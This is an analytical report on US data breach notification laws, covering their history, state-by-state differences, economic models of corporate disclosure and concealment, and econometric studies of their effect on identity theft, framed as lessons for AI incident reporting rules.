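# Measured effects of data breach notification laws and their lessons for AI incident reporting mandates

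## What breach notification laws require and how they were meant to work

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when an unauthorised person has obtained personal data it holds about them. It must often tell a state regulator too. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. The laws mostly concern what an organisation does after a breach. *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) found only 16 states that also required reasonable security practices in or alongside the notification statute.

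The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since written rules requiring AI incidents to be reported. These rules are based on much the same hope as breach notification laws, that having to disclose failures makes them rarer or less harmful. Researchers have tried for two decades to test that idea using data on breaches.

### California's law and the ChoicePoint disclosure

The California law passed partly by luck. In the symposium *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later*, Joseph Simitian (2009) recalled that as a first-term member of the State Assembly he added a notice clause to a privacy bill, at an adviser's suggestion, less than 48 hours before the filing deadline. A second adviser saw the clause as something to bargain away later. The bill passed the 80-member Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed.

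On 5 April 2002, hackers got into a state payroll database at the Teale Data Center that held records on about 265,000 state workers, including all 120 members of the legislature. The state discovered the intrusion on 7 May and told the workers on 21 May. Simitian and a senior senator, Steve Peace, put identical notification language into two bills, AB 700 and SB 1386 (the number most people now use for the law). The Assembly gave AB 700 final approval unanimously and without debate, and the law took effect on 1 July 2003.

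A breach at ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, made the law famous. Fraudsters had opened customer accounts with stolen identities and used the accounts to look up Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers and some credit reports. ChoicePoint noticed suspicious activity in September 2004. At first it notified only the roughly 35,000 victims in California, although there were about 110,000 in other states. It sent letters to the others only after pressure from the attorneys general of 19 states, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005).

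Even the total of 145,000 depended on the California statute. In its *Form 8-K* (2005), a filing for investors, ChoicePoint explained that it had counted only searches made on or after 1 July 2003, the day the law took effect. This early and widely known disclosure therefore left out any earlier exposure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later said that more than 163,000 records had been compromised, and alleged that ChoicePoint had failed to tighten its checks on customers despite subpoenas alerting it to fraud since 2001.

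Disclosure was expensive for ChoicePoint, which expected to lose $15 million to $20 million of revenue in 2005 from product lines it dropped and to spend about $2 million on credit reports and monitoring for the people affected. In 2006 it agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million in redress to settle the FTC's charges. TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law site, argued that the settlement might never have happened without the California law. That seems plausible, but most of the cost came from regulators and from the company's decision to drop those products, and a firm with a less newsworthy breach could expect to pay much less.

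Other states moved quickly. Pew Charitable Trusts counted 26 considering notification bills in spring 2005. According to Hamilton (2025), 43 states enacted laws between 2002 and 2008, and the other seven did so between 2009 and 2018, with Alabama and South Dakota last.

### How the laws differ

The trigger is the legal condition that requires a firm to report an event. California's trigger is acquisition, so a firm must send notice once it reasonably believes that an unauthorised person has acquired someone's unencrypted personal information, whether or not misuse looks likely. New Jersey's is access, so a firm must give notice even if an intruder only got into the records. Alabama's is based on risk. Jackson Walker, a law firm, says the Alabama and South Dakota statutes require notice only upon a finding of harm or substantial harm.

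Hayes coded the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia as they stood at the end of 2018. Of these 51 laws, 50 defined a breach in terms of acquisition and 16 in terms of access, including New Jersey's, the only one to use access alone. The laws differ more than these counts suggest, because many states apply a second test before a firm must notify anyone. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, counted at least 25 states where acquisition alone required notice. The others required it only where harm was reasonably likely.

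Some states reach a similar result through a harm exception, a clause that excuses notification when the firm judges that the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone. Alaska's version is demanding because the firm must investigate, conclude that there is no reasonable likelihood of harm, record that conclusion in writing and inform the attorney general. As the two rules are worded, a firm that cannot tell what the thief will do with the data must notify people in Alaska but not in Alabama. In both states the firm that would pay for disclosure makes the judgement, though Alaska's attorney general at least learns of it. TeachPrivacy criticised a federal bill for leaving this judgement to the firm. The bill would have required notice only for "a significant risk of identity theft".

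Almost every state also excuses a firm from notifying if encryption made the stolen data unreadable, which gives firms a reason to encrypt. As more firms do so, reported breaches can fall even if break-ins do not.

Whether an organization must notify the attorney general usually depends on how many residents a breach affects. The law firm Haynes Boone lists thresholds of 250 residents in South Dakota and 1,000 in Alabama. Washington lets individuals sue over violations of its notification law, while Alabama gives them no explicit right to do so. Colorado sets a 30-day deadline for notice and Texas a 60-day deadline, while Alaska requires notice in "the most expeditious time possible".

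For the position on 1 January 2026 the best single source is Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey by an advocacy group that also keeps a public database of breaches. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, it found:

- 20 of 51 set a numeric deadline for telling consumers (five at 30 days, ten at 45 and five at 60), and the other 31 use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay"
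- 36 require notice to the attorney general or another state agency, but only 21 run a public portal where anyone can look the breaches up
- 24 give individuals an explicit right to sue

Counts like these depend a little on the coder. Hamilton, for instance, lists Maryland with a 45-day deadline and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse does not.

California joined the states with a 30-day deadline when the governor signed SB 446 in October 2025. Notice had been slow under the old standard. In its analysis *SB 446* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that many of the roughly 240 large breaches reported to the state in the first half of 2025 had begun more than a year earlier. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse calculated that only about 10 percent of California notifications from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day limit. That figure probably overstates how much delay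 the new rule can prevent, because it appears to count from the date of the breach. The statutory clock starts when the firm discovers the breach or is told of it, and some intrusions go unnoticed for months.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), lets a firm exceed the new deadline to accommodate law enforcement, or when it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The second exception restores much of the discretion firms had before. A firm that notifies more than 500 Californians must also send the attorney general a sample copy of its letter within 15 days of notifying consumers, so the attorney general can learn of a breach after the victims do. An earlier version started the 15 days when the firm discovered the breach. Industry objected, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446* (2025) records, that firms would not yet know how many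 people a breach affected and would over-report to be safe.

### The victim's address decides which law applies

A state's notification law protects that state's residents, wherever the firm is located. In an example from Romanosky and colleagues, an Oregon retailer that loses data on Californians owes them the notice that California law requires. A national firm with customers in every state has to comply with all 51 laws after a single breach, while a community college or a hospital may only have to comply with one.

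A firm's headquarters is a poor guide to which breach notification laws it faces. ChoicePoint's home state had no notification law, but California's law still applied to it. A study of security practices that classifies firms by home state will therefore treat some firms as not covered when they are.

Second, one state's law can benefit people in other states. Simitian had hoped for this, reasoning that a company would find it awkward to warn only its Californian customers. ChoicePoint ended up applying California's criteria in every state. People in states without a law therefore got some of the benefit, which makes those states less useful to researchers as a comparison group.

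### Three channels from disclosure to less harm

Lawmakers and researchers have thought that a reporting duty might do good through three channels. In the deterrence channel, firms invest in security to avoid the cost of disclosure. In the precaution channel, people who receive notices protect themselves. In the learning channel, regulators, researchers and other firms use the reports to understand and prevent later incidents. Each channel depends on a series of steps and has no effect if any step fails.

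| Channel | Step | What researchers would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Managers expect a breach to become public | Firms detect most breaches and report them |
| | Disclosure hurts the firm | Lost customers, lawsuits, a lower share price or dearer credit after a notice |
| | Firms spend to avoid that | Larger security budgets, more encryption and faster patching, including at firms that have had no breach |
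| | Fewer breaches happen | A fall in actual breaches, as distinct from reported ones |
| Precaution | The notice arrives in time | A short gap between the theft and the letter |
| | The recipient reads and understands it | People remember the letter and can say what it advised |
| | The recipient acts | More credit freezes, closed accounts and new passwords than among similar people who got no letter |
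| | The action blocks the fraud | Lower losses among those who acted |
| Learning | Firms explain what went wrong | Reports that give causes as well as the kinds of data lost |
| | Others can read the reports | Public records that allow comparison across firms |
| | Someone changes a rule or a practice as a result | Changes traceable to the reports, then fewer breaches of the same kind |

Simitian said the California law's core purpose was precaution, because people cannot protect themselves from a theft they have not heard about. Deterrence was a further goal, and he thought "shame and cost" would push organisations to improve. Learning from breaches became a goal later. The original statute did not require firms to send the state anything, and in 2009 Simitian was still trying to add a duty to file a copy of each notice. Even now, the attorney general gets a copy of the consumer letter,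 which need contain only a general description of the incident and so may offer little to anyone studying causes.

How much a breach notice helped people protect themselves also varied by state and year, because it depended on tools that the notification laws did not supply. One such tool is a credit freeze, which stops lenders from checking a person's credit file and so keeps a thief from opening accounts in that person's name. Chris Hoofnagle, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Pew Charitable Trusts in 2005 that the freeze mattered much more than notice. At the time, only California, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont offered one. Freezes became free nationwide only in 2018, under a federal law that Hayes describes.

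Critics doubted these laws from early on. According to Romanosky and colleagues, the legal scholar Fred Cate argued that a letter merely shifts the burden to the victim when a breach causes harm, and is a needless cost when it doesn't. Cate also warned that people who receive too many notices stop paying attention. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin argued that businesses already bear most of the cost of identity fraud and so have enough reason to prevent it. This last objection looks weak, because the bank or shop that absorbs a fraudulent charge is often not the company that lost the data, whose behaviour the law is meant to change.

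Cate's point about too many letters is harder to dismiss, and it reveals a conflict between the channels through which notification laws were meant to work. A harm exception spares people pointless warnings, which should help them take precautions. But if a firm never has to disclose a breach, its reputation doesn't suffer, and outsiders usually learn nothing from the breach.

Deterrence and precaution both predict less identity theft, so a drop in theft after a law passes does not by itself show whether firms protected data better or customers took more care. Breach counts do not show this either. As Romanosky and colleagues point out, breaches enter the statistics once firms have to disclose them, so a new law makes breaches appear to rise even if nothing else changes.

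### Comparing states that adopted at different times

Researchers could try to isolate the effect of the laws because states passed them in different years, a pattern known as staggered adoption. Until 2018, some states had a law and others did not yet. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. The numbers below are invented.

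| Identity theft reports per 100,000 residents | 2004 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law takes effect in 2005) | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| State B (no law) | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −7 |

Identity theft rose by 15 in State B, which shows how much it would have risen in State A without the law. State A would have gone from 80 to 95, but it reached only 88, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 7. Looking only at State A would suggest that the law raised theft by 8, which would be wrong if theft was rising everywhere. Comparing the two states only in 2006 would show A doing worse by 13, but that would not be an effect of the law if A had always had more theft.

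The comparison is more convincing because states adopted their laws at different times. If State B adopts a law in 2008 while State C still has none, the researcher can repeat the comparison with B as the state with a law and C as the state without one. A coincidence could explain a single result, but to explain the same result in many states, it would have to recur in each one in the year its law was adopted. Romanosky and colleagues used this kind of design for their early estimate that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 5.7 percent.

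The estimate is valid only if A and B would have moved in parallel without the law, which may not be true here because states were passing credit freeze laws in the same years. In 2005, four states had them and 19 more were considering them. If State A adopted both laws together, the estimate for notification would include any effect of the freeze law. Spillover across state borders could bias the estimate in the other direction. If letters sent under other states' laws kept State B at 75 when it would otherwise have reached 78, the true effect in State A would be a reduction of 10, and the estimate of 7 would be too small.

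Most of the useful comparisons between states with and without a notification law come from a few years in the mid-2000s, because 43 states had adopted one by the end of 2008. Online commerce and identity theft were both changing fast in those years. Every state has had a law since 2018, so newer studies have to use differences between the laws or changes to them, such as California's move to a 30-day deadline while 31 jurisdictions still set no numeric deadline.

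## Economic models of when a firm will report

Notification laws can do little about breaches that firms keep to themselves. Often only the firm and the thief know of a breach, and disclosing it is expensive, so a firm may not comply. Economists model the firm as a cost minimiser that reports when reporting costs less than staying silent. Many firms presumably comply simply because the law requires it, so the models apply best to firms that are tempted not to.

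### Weighing disclosure against the risk of exposure

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a firm an amount D, which covers letters, lawsuits and lost customers. If the firm conceals the incident, it comes to light anyway with probability q. The firm then pays D after all, plus a penalty P for the concealment. Concealment costs q(D + P) on average and reporting costs D for certain, so the firm reports only if

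P > D(1 − q)/q

Suppose an incident would cost a firm $20 million if it became public (D), and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered (q). With no penalty, concealment costs $2 million on average, $18 million less than reporting. The penalty for concealment must exceed $180 million before reporting is cheaper. SB 53, California's AI incident law, caps the penalty at $1 million. With that penalty and the same q, reporting is cheaper only when D is below about $110,000.

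| Chance that a concealed incident comes to light | Penalty needed if disclosure costs $20 million | Highest disclosure cost at which a firm reports if the penalty is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $0.11 million |
| 25% | $60 million | $0.33 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $1 million |
| 90% | $2.2 million | $9 million |

Raising the chance of exposure from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty to one ninth. Some of that increase can come from employees who leak or thieves who publish what they stole, at no cost to the regulator.

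Besides the statutory fine, P also includes any extra damage a firm suffers because it hid the incident, such as angrier customers or managers who lose their jobs. Firms may therefore still report some $20 million incidents even if the fine is capped at $1 million. But if q is 0.1, these other costs would have to make up the remaining $179 million.

With q held fixed, the inequality implies that firms conceal the incidents that are most expensive to disclose. This might not hold in practice, because a big incident usually involves more people and is harder to keep quiet. We can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

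### Audits and sanctions

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, derive the same condition from a fuller model, which the *Journal of Cybersecurity* published in 2016. The players are a regulator and two identical firms, and the model works like this:

1. Each firm decides how much to spend on security. Spending lowers the chance of a breach, with diminishing returns, but a breach at one firm can spread to the other.
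2. A firm that suffers a breach may or may not detect it. The paper's charts assume that firms miss 20 percent of breaches, based on a 1999 test in which the best detection systems caught about 80 percent of attacks.
3. A firm that detects a breach decides whether to report it to an authority, which costs it D.
4. The authority uses the report to help the other firm protect itself.
5. The regulator audits firms at random. An audit always finds a breach, and a firm that did not report it pays D plus a sanction.

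A firm gains nothing from its own report, because the authority's advice helps only the other firm. Without audits, no firm reports if disclosure costs anything, whatever the sanction. With audits, firms report once the audit probability reaches D/(D + P). This threshold follows from rearranging the earlier inequality, with audits as the only way to discover a concealed breach.

Laube and Böhme apply this to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the disclosure cost and the sanction both equal the direct damage from a breach, and audits find every breach, the regulator has to audit half of these firms, or 40,000, in each period. If audits found only half of the breaches, the regulator would have to audit every firm.

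The regulator could get firms to report and still leave society worse off, because reports and audits have costs. Laube and Böhme conclude that an enforced duty lowers total costs when breaches spread easily between firms, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches and the regulator is good at turning reports into useful advice. The first condition matters partly because a firm gains less from its own security if a breach can reach it through the other firm. When breaches spread easily and there are no audits, both firms in the model can spend nothing on security. Audits can get them to invest, although very frequent audits make them spend too much.

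These conditions are probably too strict for breach notification laws like California's. Laube and Böhme leave out consumers, so their model has no precaution channel. They also count a firm's entire disclosure cost as a loss to society. Paperwork is such a loss, but when customers leave a breached firm for a safer rival, the rival gains much of what the breached firm loses. The model fits better in the case they set out to study, where a firm reports only to an authority.

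### Firms that never detected the breach

An auditor who finds an unreported breach may not be able to tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. In Laube and Böhme's model, both kinds of firm face the sanction. They warn that a regulator who raises sanctions to save on audits will harm firms that had not noticed their breaches.

In the model, the harm comes from the spread of outcomes rather than the average. For the $20 million incident, with a q of 0.1 and a penalty of $180 million, a firm that missed its breach has a one in ten chance of paying $200 million. With a q of 0.5 and a penalty of $20 million, it has an even chance of paying $40 million. Both average $20 million, which is what the firm would have paid if it had detected and reported the breach. The first policy needs far fewer audits, but it could bankrupt the unlucky firms, which might have done nothing wrong.

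An alternative is to penalise only firms that knew. This is fairer, but the regulator then has to prove what the firm knew, so a penalty is less likely. It also changes a firm's incentive to find out.

### A duty to report can weaken the motive to look

Firms decide how closely to monitor their systems long before they have anything to report. Suppose the firm in the illustration has a breach that it will find only if it looks, and the law penalises only knowing concealment. If the firm doesn't look, the breach comes to light with probability 0.1 and costs it $2 million on average. If it looks, and the penalty is large enough to make it report, the breach costs $20 million, so finding it leaves the firm $18 million worse off on average.

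The firm may still want to monitor for breaches, because discovering one early lets it stop the intruder. But under a reporting duty, monitoring pays only if it prevents damage worth $18 million more than the monitoring costs. Without the duty, the firm could fix the problem without disclosing it and face the same $2 million risk as a firm that never found the breach, so monitoring would pay whenever it saved more than it cost.

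A small penalty hardly affects monitoring. With a $1 million penalty, knowing about the breach costs the firm only $0.1 million more than not knowing, but the firm conceals what it finds and the regulator gets no report. If the law excuses firms that don't know about a breach, a penalty large enough to make them report also makes it valuable for them not to know.

The effect reverses if the penalty also covers breaches that the firm never detected. At a penalty of $180 million, an undetected breach costs the firm as much on average as a reported one, and above that the firm is better off knowing. This is why Laube and Böhme expect audits to encourage spending on detection. In a second model, from *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), firms divide their money between detecting breaches and preventing them. Firms under a reporting duty spent too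 much on detection and too little on prevention, though some enforcement practices could shift spending back towards prevention. So a reporting duty can increase or reduce monitoring, depending largely on how the law treats a firm that didn't know about a breach.

Environmental regulators face a similar problem with firms that audit their own compliance. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, consider the argument that firms avoid such audits because they fear regulators will use the findings against them. They propose making fines depend on how hard the firm investigated. Applied to data breaches, this would mean that a firm that monitored its systems well and still missed an intruder would pay a smaller fine than one that kept no logs. A regulator would have to judge that effort, which may be easier than judging what the firm knew.

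Studies of pollution offer some evidence on this. Guerrero and Innes studied industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when some states protected firms that audited themselves and reported their violations. Keeping audit findings privileged, or granting limited immunity from penalties, tended to reduce toxic pollution. Sweeping immunity increased it, because firms had less reason to prevent pollution. The effects may differ in size for data breaches, where an intruder is trying to stay hidden. But the study suggests that firms respond to how they are treated after they look for problems, and that a regulator can be too lenient as well as too harsh.

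### Firms that wait before disclosing

A firm can also say nothing for now and see what happens. Perdikakis (2025), in *Strategic Incentives and Regulation in Cyber Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, models a firm that knows it has suffered a breach but doesn't know whether it can conceal it for good. While it waits, it may succeed in covering up the breach, or someone may expose it. The longer it goes without succeeding, the more it doubts that it can. It discloses once its belief that the breach is concealable falls to

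p* = (μ + r)(V − G) / (λ(S − V))

V is what the firm is worth to its owners after it discloses, and S is what it is worth after a successful cover-up. G is its value if it stays silent forever about a breach it cannot conceal. A concealable breach is covered up at rate λ, exposure occurs at rate μ, and r is the discount rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is $10 million, G is $2 million, λ is 1 per year and μ + r is 0.2 per year, and that the firm initially thinks it has an even chance of being able to conceal the breach. If it keeps $6 million after disclosing, p* is 0.2 and it waits about 17 months. If it keeps $7 million, it waits about 8 months. If it keeps $8 million, it discloses at once.

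Leniency towards firms that come forward speeds up disclosure, but it also lowers the penalty firms expect from a breach, so they invest less in preventing one. Perdikakis finds that the regulator should always impose the heaviest penalty a firm can pay if its breach is exposed before it discloses. If the regulator wants firms to invest in prevention, it should treat those that disclose as leniently as it can without removing the incentive to invest. Where this still leaves long delays, the regulator may do better to give up on encouraging investment and reward immediate disclosure.

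This conflict disappears if the regulator can verify how long the firm waited and the firm has no private information about its chances of concealment. A simple deadline is then enough. The regulator treats the firm tolerably if it discloses immediately and as harshly as possible if it delays at all. If firms do have private information, those pessimistic about concealment disclose immediately and optimistic ones still wait.

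The deadline result is of limited use because a regulator may be able to work out when a breach began but not when the firm discovered it. Perdikakis notes that a firm that discovers its breach even slightly late might then never disclose it, since it has already lost the better treatment. California's new 30-day limit avoids this problem by counting from discovery, but the firm holds most of the evidence of when it discovered the breach. Critics of disclosure deadlines suspect that firms manipulate information about incidents to gain time, and this concern prompted the research described in HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*.

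Waiting can also make a firm more optimistic. Perdikakis considers a case where a breach that can't be concealed tends to come out sooner than a cover-up of a concealable one tends to succeed. Each month in which neither happens makes the firm more confident that it can conceal the breach, so it discloses either at once or never. The firm in the thesis doesn't choose how closely to monitor its systems, so the model can't show whether a strict deadline would discourage firms from looking for breaches.

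### From disclosure to prevention

The deterrence channel also needs disclosure to change what firms spend on security. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti (2014), in *Public disclosure of data breaches*, model a firm that first chooses how much to spend on prevention, x. If a breach happens, the firm chooses how much to do about the consequences while consumers choose how carefully to protect themselves. The firm's expected cost is

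c(x) + p(x)[i + d + r + αH]

Here c(x) is the cost of prevention and p(x) is the probability of a breach. The terms in brackets are the cost of investigating the breach (i), the cost of notifying and helping customers (d), the damage to the firm's reputation (r) and the share α of consumers' losses H that the firm must cover. Without disclosure the firm would pay only i. Disclosure adds the other terms, so a breach costs more and the firm spends more to avoid one.

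The paper runs a simulation with invented cost functions. The firm's best choice then leads to a breach probability of about 26 percent without disclosure and 22 percent with it. Adding a fixed fine of 5 (i is 15 on the same scale) lowers it to about 20 percent. The fine doesn't improve the clean-up, because the firm pays the same amount however well it treats its customers afterwards. The direction of these effects holds more generally, but their sizes depend on the invented functions.

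The paper also argues that total costs are lowest when the firm covers some of consumers' losses but not all. A firm that covers nothing neglects those losses, and consumers who are fully compensated have no reason to protect themselves. The argument holds only if consumers have a precaution worth taking. With the functions used in the simulation, they never have one, whatever share of the loss they bear, so total costs are lowest when the firm pays for everything. Similarly, the case for leaving part of the loss with consumers was weaker before credit freezes were widely available.

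Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti leave undisclosed breaches out of the model, partly because privacy lawyers told them that firms are well aware of the consequences of breaking notification laws. If some firms do conceal breaches, they will also spend less on preventing them. In the earlier illustration with a $1 million penalty, a firm that plans to conceal expects each breach to cost $2.1 million instead of $20 million.

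Perdikakis's thesis also contains a model of reputation, which makes a similar assumption that people learn about breaches. A digital platform runs for two periods, and its users cannot see how much it spends on security. They judge the risk by whether a breach happens in the first period, and some may leave, so the platform invests in security to keep them. Perdikakis finds that limits on data collection tied to a firm's history of breaches can make consumers better off, but this policy also requires people to learn about breaches.

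### The numbers the models need

The cost of disclosure is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti cite a 2013 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which the average breach cost $5.4 million. Investigation accounted for about $0.4 million, so a firm might save roughly $5 million by staying silent. At a q of 0.1, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $45 million. The survey covered a small sample of firms, and its average is a poor estimate of what the largest breaches cost.

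Their estimates of α, 0.47 for 2003, 0.43 for 2005 and 0.67 for 2006, are less reliable. One gets these figures by comparing all of the victims' out-of-pocket costs with only 20 percent of the money stolen, the share of identity theft they attribute to breaches. Taking 20 percent of both amounts gives about 0.9 in each year. Even that is too high, because banks and shops, not the breached firm, bore much of the remaining loss.

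The chance of exposure, q, is much harder to measure. Researchers can count the concealed breaches that later became public, but to estimate q they also need to know how many never did. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) is one of the few studies of unreported breaches. An estimate of unreported breaches would also have to separate those that firms concealed from those they failed to detect, because heavier penalties for concealment could lead firms to conceal fewer breaches but also to detect fewer.

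There is also little evidence on whether authorities turn reports into advice that prevents breaches elsewhere. Laube and Böhme acknowledge that their case for mandatory reporting depends on optimistic assumptions about this. Böhme and Laube's (2017) survey of the wider literature, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical tests are often missing.

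Data on security budgets would be of limited help in judging a reporting law. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) describes a 2003 model by Gordon and colleagues in which information from another firm can replace some of a firm's own security spending. In that model, a law that makes firms share information reduces their spending but can still leave society better off. If budgets fell after a reporting law took effect, firms might be learning from each other, or they might have stopped looking for breaches that they would have to report.

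## Identity theft before and after the laws

Nobody knows how many breaches firms conceal, but the government counts the complaints that some victims of identity theft make, so researchers have tried to judge notification laws by comparing complaints in states with and without one. In the best-known study, published in 2011, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent. Their first version, from 2008, had found no effect, and the 6.1 percent probably doesn't mean what their wording suggests.

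### Complaints as a measure of identity theft

The main studies all use complaints to the FTC, which set up a clearinghouse for identity theft reports in November 1999. Its database, Consumer Sentinel, also includes complaints made to police, other agencies and some companies. Only law enforcement can see the individual records. Romanosky and colleagues obtained monthly state totals through a freedom of information request, while *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses the FTC's published annual totals.

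Few victims of identity theft complain to the FTC. Its data for 2005 contain about 248,000 reports, while the research firm Javelin estimated from a survey that there were 8.9 million victims that year. The reports therefore cover fewer than 3 percent of victims, and those victims are not typical. In a government survey for 2005, about 45 percent of victims had an existing credit card misused, compared with 11 or 12 percent of the people who complained to the FTC. Someone whose bank cancels a fraudulent charge presumably has little reason to report it to a federal agency.

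Using complaints to measure identity theft would not bias a comparison between states if the share of victims who complain stayed the same when a law took effect, but that share may change. A breach letter can prompt people to check their accounts, find fraud and report it, so complaints could rise even if theft fell. In their 2008 draft, Romanosky and colleagues found about 1.2 more complaints per 100,000 people six months after adoption, which is consistent with this explanation, although the result did not hold in their later data. To control for public awareness, they counted how often two newspapers in each state used the phrase "identity theft" in each half-year. Their estimate held up with this control, but newspaper coverage is a rough measure of how people respond to a private letter.

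Another weakness of the database is its uneven sources. Kesari notes that attorneys general and consumer agencies in 25 states contribute directly, which probably raises those states' counts. If an agency began contributing around the time its state tightened the law, the resulting jump in complaints would look like an effect of the law.

Most complaints also leave the cause of the theft unclear. In a survey for the FTC, 56 percent of victims didn't know how the thief got their information, and only 12 percent traced it to their dealings with a company. Notification laws can do little to prevent identity theft that starts with a stolen wallet or a dishonest relative. Thieves may also wait months or years before using stolen data, so some of the theft that follows a new law may come from earlier breaches.

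### The 2002–2009 regression

Romanosky and colleagues grouped the monthly totals into half-years, the shortest period in which they expected firms to be able to improve their security. Fifty states over 16 half-years gave them 800 observations. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a law, and Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi, New Mexico and South Dakota did not. Their preferred model is

log(reports) = β × law + controls + state effect + period effect + error

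The variable "law" is 1 once a state's notification law is in force and 0 before. The state effect is a separate constant for each state, which accounts for lasting differences such as Arizona's high rate of theft. The period effect accounts for anything that changes reports in all states together, such as a national news story. So β measures the proportional fall in a state's reports, relative to other states, once its law took effect.

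The controls include income, unemployment, population, credit freeze laws and a federal right to free annual credit reports, which Congress phased in from west to east between December 2004 and September 2005. Complaints about other kinds of fraud serve as a proxy for causes of identity theft other than breaches.

β came out at −0.057 with a standard error of 0.020, which is a fall of 5.7 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. When the authors used reports per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the fall was 4.1 percent and only marginally significant. They preferred the logarithm partly because that model explained more of the variation (an R² of 0.86 against 0.76), but R² values for two different outcome variables aren't comparable. There is a better reason to prefer it. In 2006 Arizona had 149 reports per 100,000 people and Vermont 29, and a law is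 more likely to cut theft by a similar proportion in both states than by the same number per head.

Rerunning the model without any one state, or without any one year from 2005 to 2009, did not overturn the result. The states whose omission changed the result most were generally those that had never adopted a law, which makes sense because only those few states could serve as a comparison throughout.

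They also checked whether states with more identity theft had passed laws sooner, and found no pattern. This is only partly reassuring, because the state effects already remove differences in the level of theft. The bigger danger is that theft was on a different trend in the early-adopting states. The states that adopted in 2005 had the largest increases in reports, both before and after adoption. This could hide an effect of the law or create the appearance of one, depending on whether the rise would otherwise have continued or levelled off.

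Nearly all of the estimated effect came from the more urban states, where identity theft reports fell by about 10 percent, compared with a statistically insignificant 1 percent elsewhere. Stricter laws, as judged by what triggered notification, which organisations were covered and whether individuals could sue, did no better than weaker ones.

### From no effect to 6.1 percent

The estimate grew as the authors added years of data.

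| Version | Years of data | Estimated fall in identity theft |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop draft, June 2008 | 2002–2006 | 0.1 percent, not significant |
| Version in Schneier's essay, January 2009 | 2002–2007 | 2 percent |
| Later draft | 2002–2009 | 5.7 percent, significant |
| Published article, 2011 | 2002–2009 | 6.1 percent |

The 2008 draft covered 50 states and the District of Columbia, for 510 observations. Romanosky and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.03 reports per 100,000 people, against an average of 30.4, with a standard error of 0.63. The trade publication Bank Technology News ran this under the headline that the laws don't reduce identity theft. A post on Adam Shostack's security blog, *Please read more carefully*, objected that the data might be too weak to reveal an effect. The objection was fair only up to a point. The draft's 95 percent interval ran from a fall of about 4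 percent to a rise of about 4 percent, so a modest effect was still possible, but one as large as 6 percent looked unlikely for those years.

The 2 percent figure comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who reported it in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2009) as the finding of a version with data for 2002 to 2007. He did not mention whether it was statistically significant.

Romanosky, a coauthor, later attributed the reversal to extending the data to 2009 in a blog post, *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011). The extension added observations, covered a longer period with the laws in force, and gave firms and consumers time to respond. It also changed the comparison by raising the share of observations with a law in force from 14 percent in the first draft to 38 percent in the later one.

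But the later draft also changed the model by dropping the District of Columbia and some economic controls and making the logarithm of reports the main outcome. Using reports per 100,000 people in both drafts, the estimate rose from 0.1 percent to 4.1 percent, so most of the change came from the new years and controls. The switch to logarithms added the remaining 1.6 points and made the result clearly rather than marginally significant. The change from 5.7 to 6.1 percent is small compared with the confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent.

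### What the 6.1 percent is a percentage of

According to the abstract of the 2011 article, identity theft caused by data breaches fell by 6.1 percent, and breaches accounted for up to 35 percent of known identity thefts. If that wording is right and the share was 35 percent, all identity theft fell by 0.35 × 6.1, or about 2.1 percent. But if 6.1 percent is the fall in all reported identity theft, and only theft from breaches fell, then with the same share, theft from breaches fell by 6.1/0.35, or about 17 percent.

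The regression supports the second reading, because its outcome is the logarithm of all reported thefts, whatever their cause. Romanosky and colleagues defend the first reading with a short proof. If the law prevents some thefts that come from breaches and doesn't affect the others, total thefts fall by the same number as thefts from breaches, so a regression on the total recovers the right number. This is correct for numbers but not for percentages. If 35 of 100 thefts come from breaches, preventing 6 of those 35 reduces total thefts by 6 percent and thefts from breaches by 17 percent.

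The share of identity theft that comes from breaches therefore matters a great deal, and 35 percent is a high estimate. It comes from a Javelin survey and covers only victims who knew the cause. Thefts by corrupt employees make up 15 of the 35 percentage points, and thefts of data from companies that handled the victim's finances make up only 6. Romanosky's blog post uses 20 percent, and the FTC's survey traced 12 percent of thefts to firms.

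| Fall in all reported identity theft | Implied fall in theft from breaches if they cause 35 percent | If they cause 20 percent | If they cause 12 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent (low end of the draft's interval) | 5 percent | 9 percent | 14 percent |
| 4.1 percent (draft, reports per 100,000) | 12 percent | 21 percent | 34 percent |
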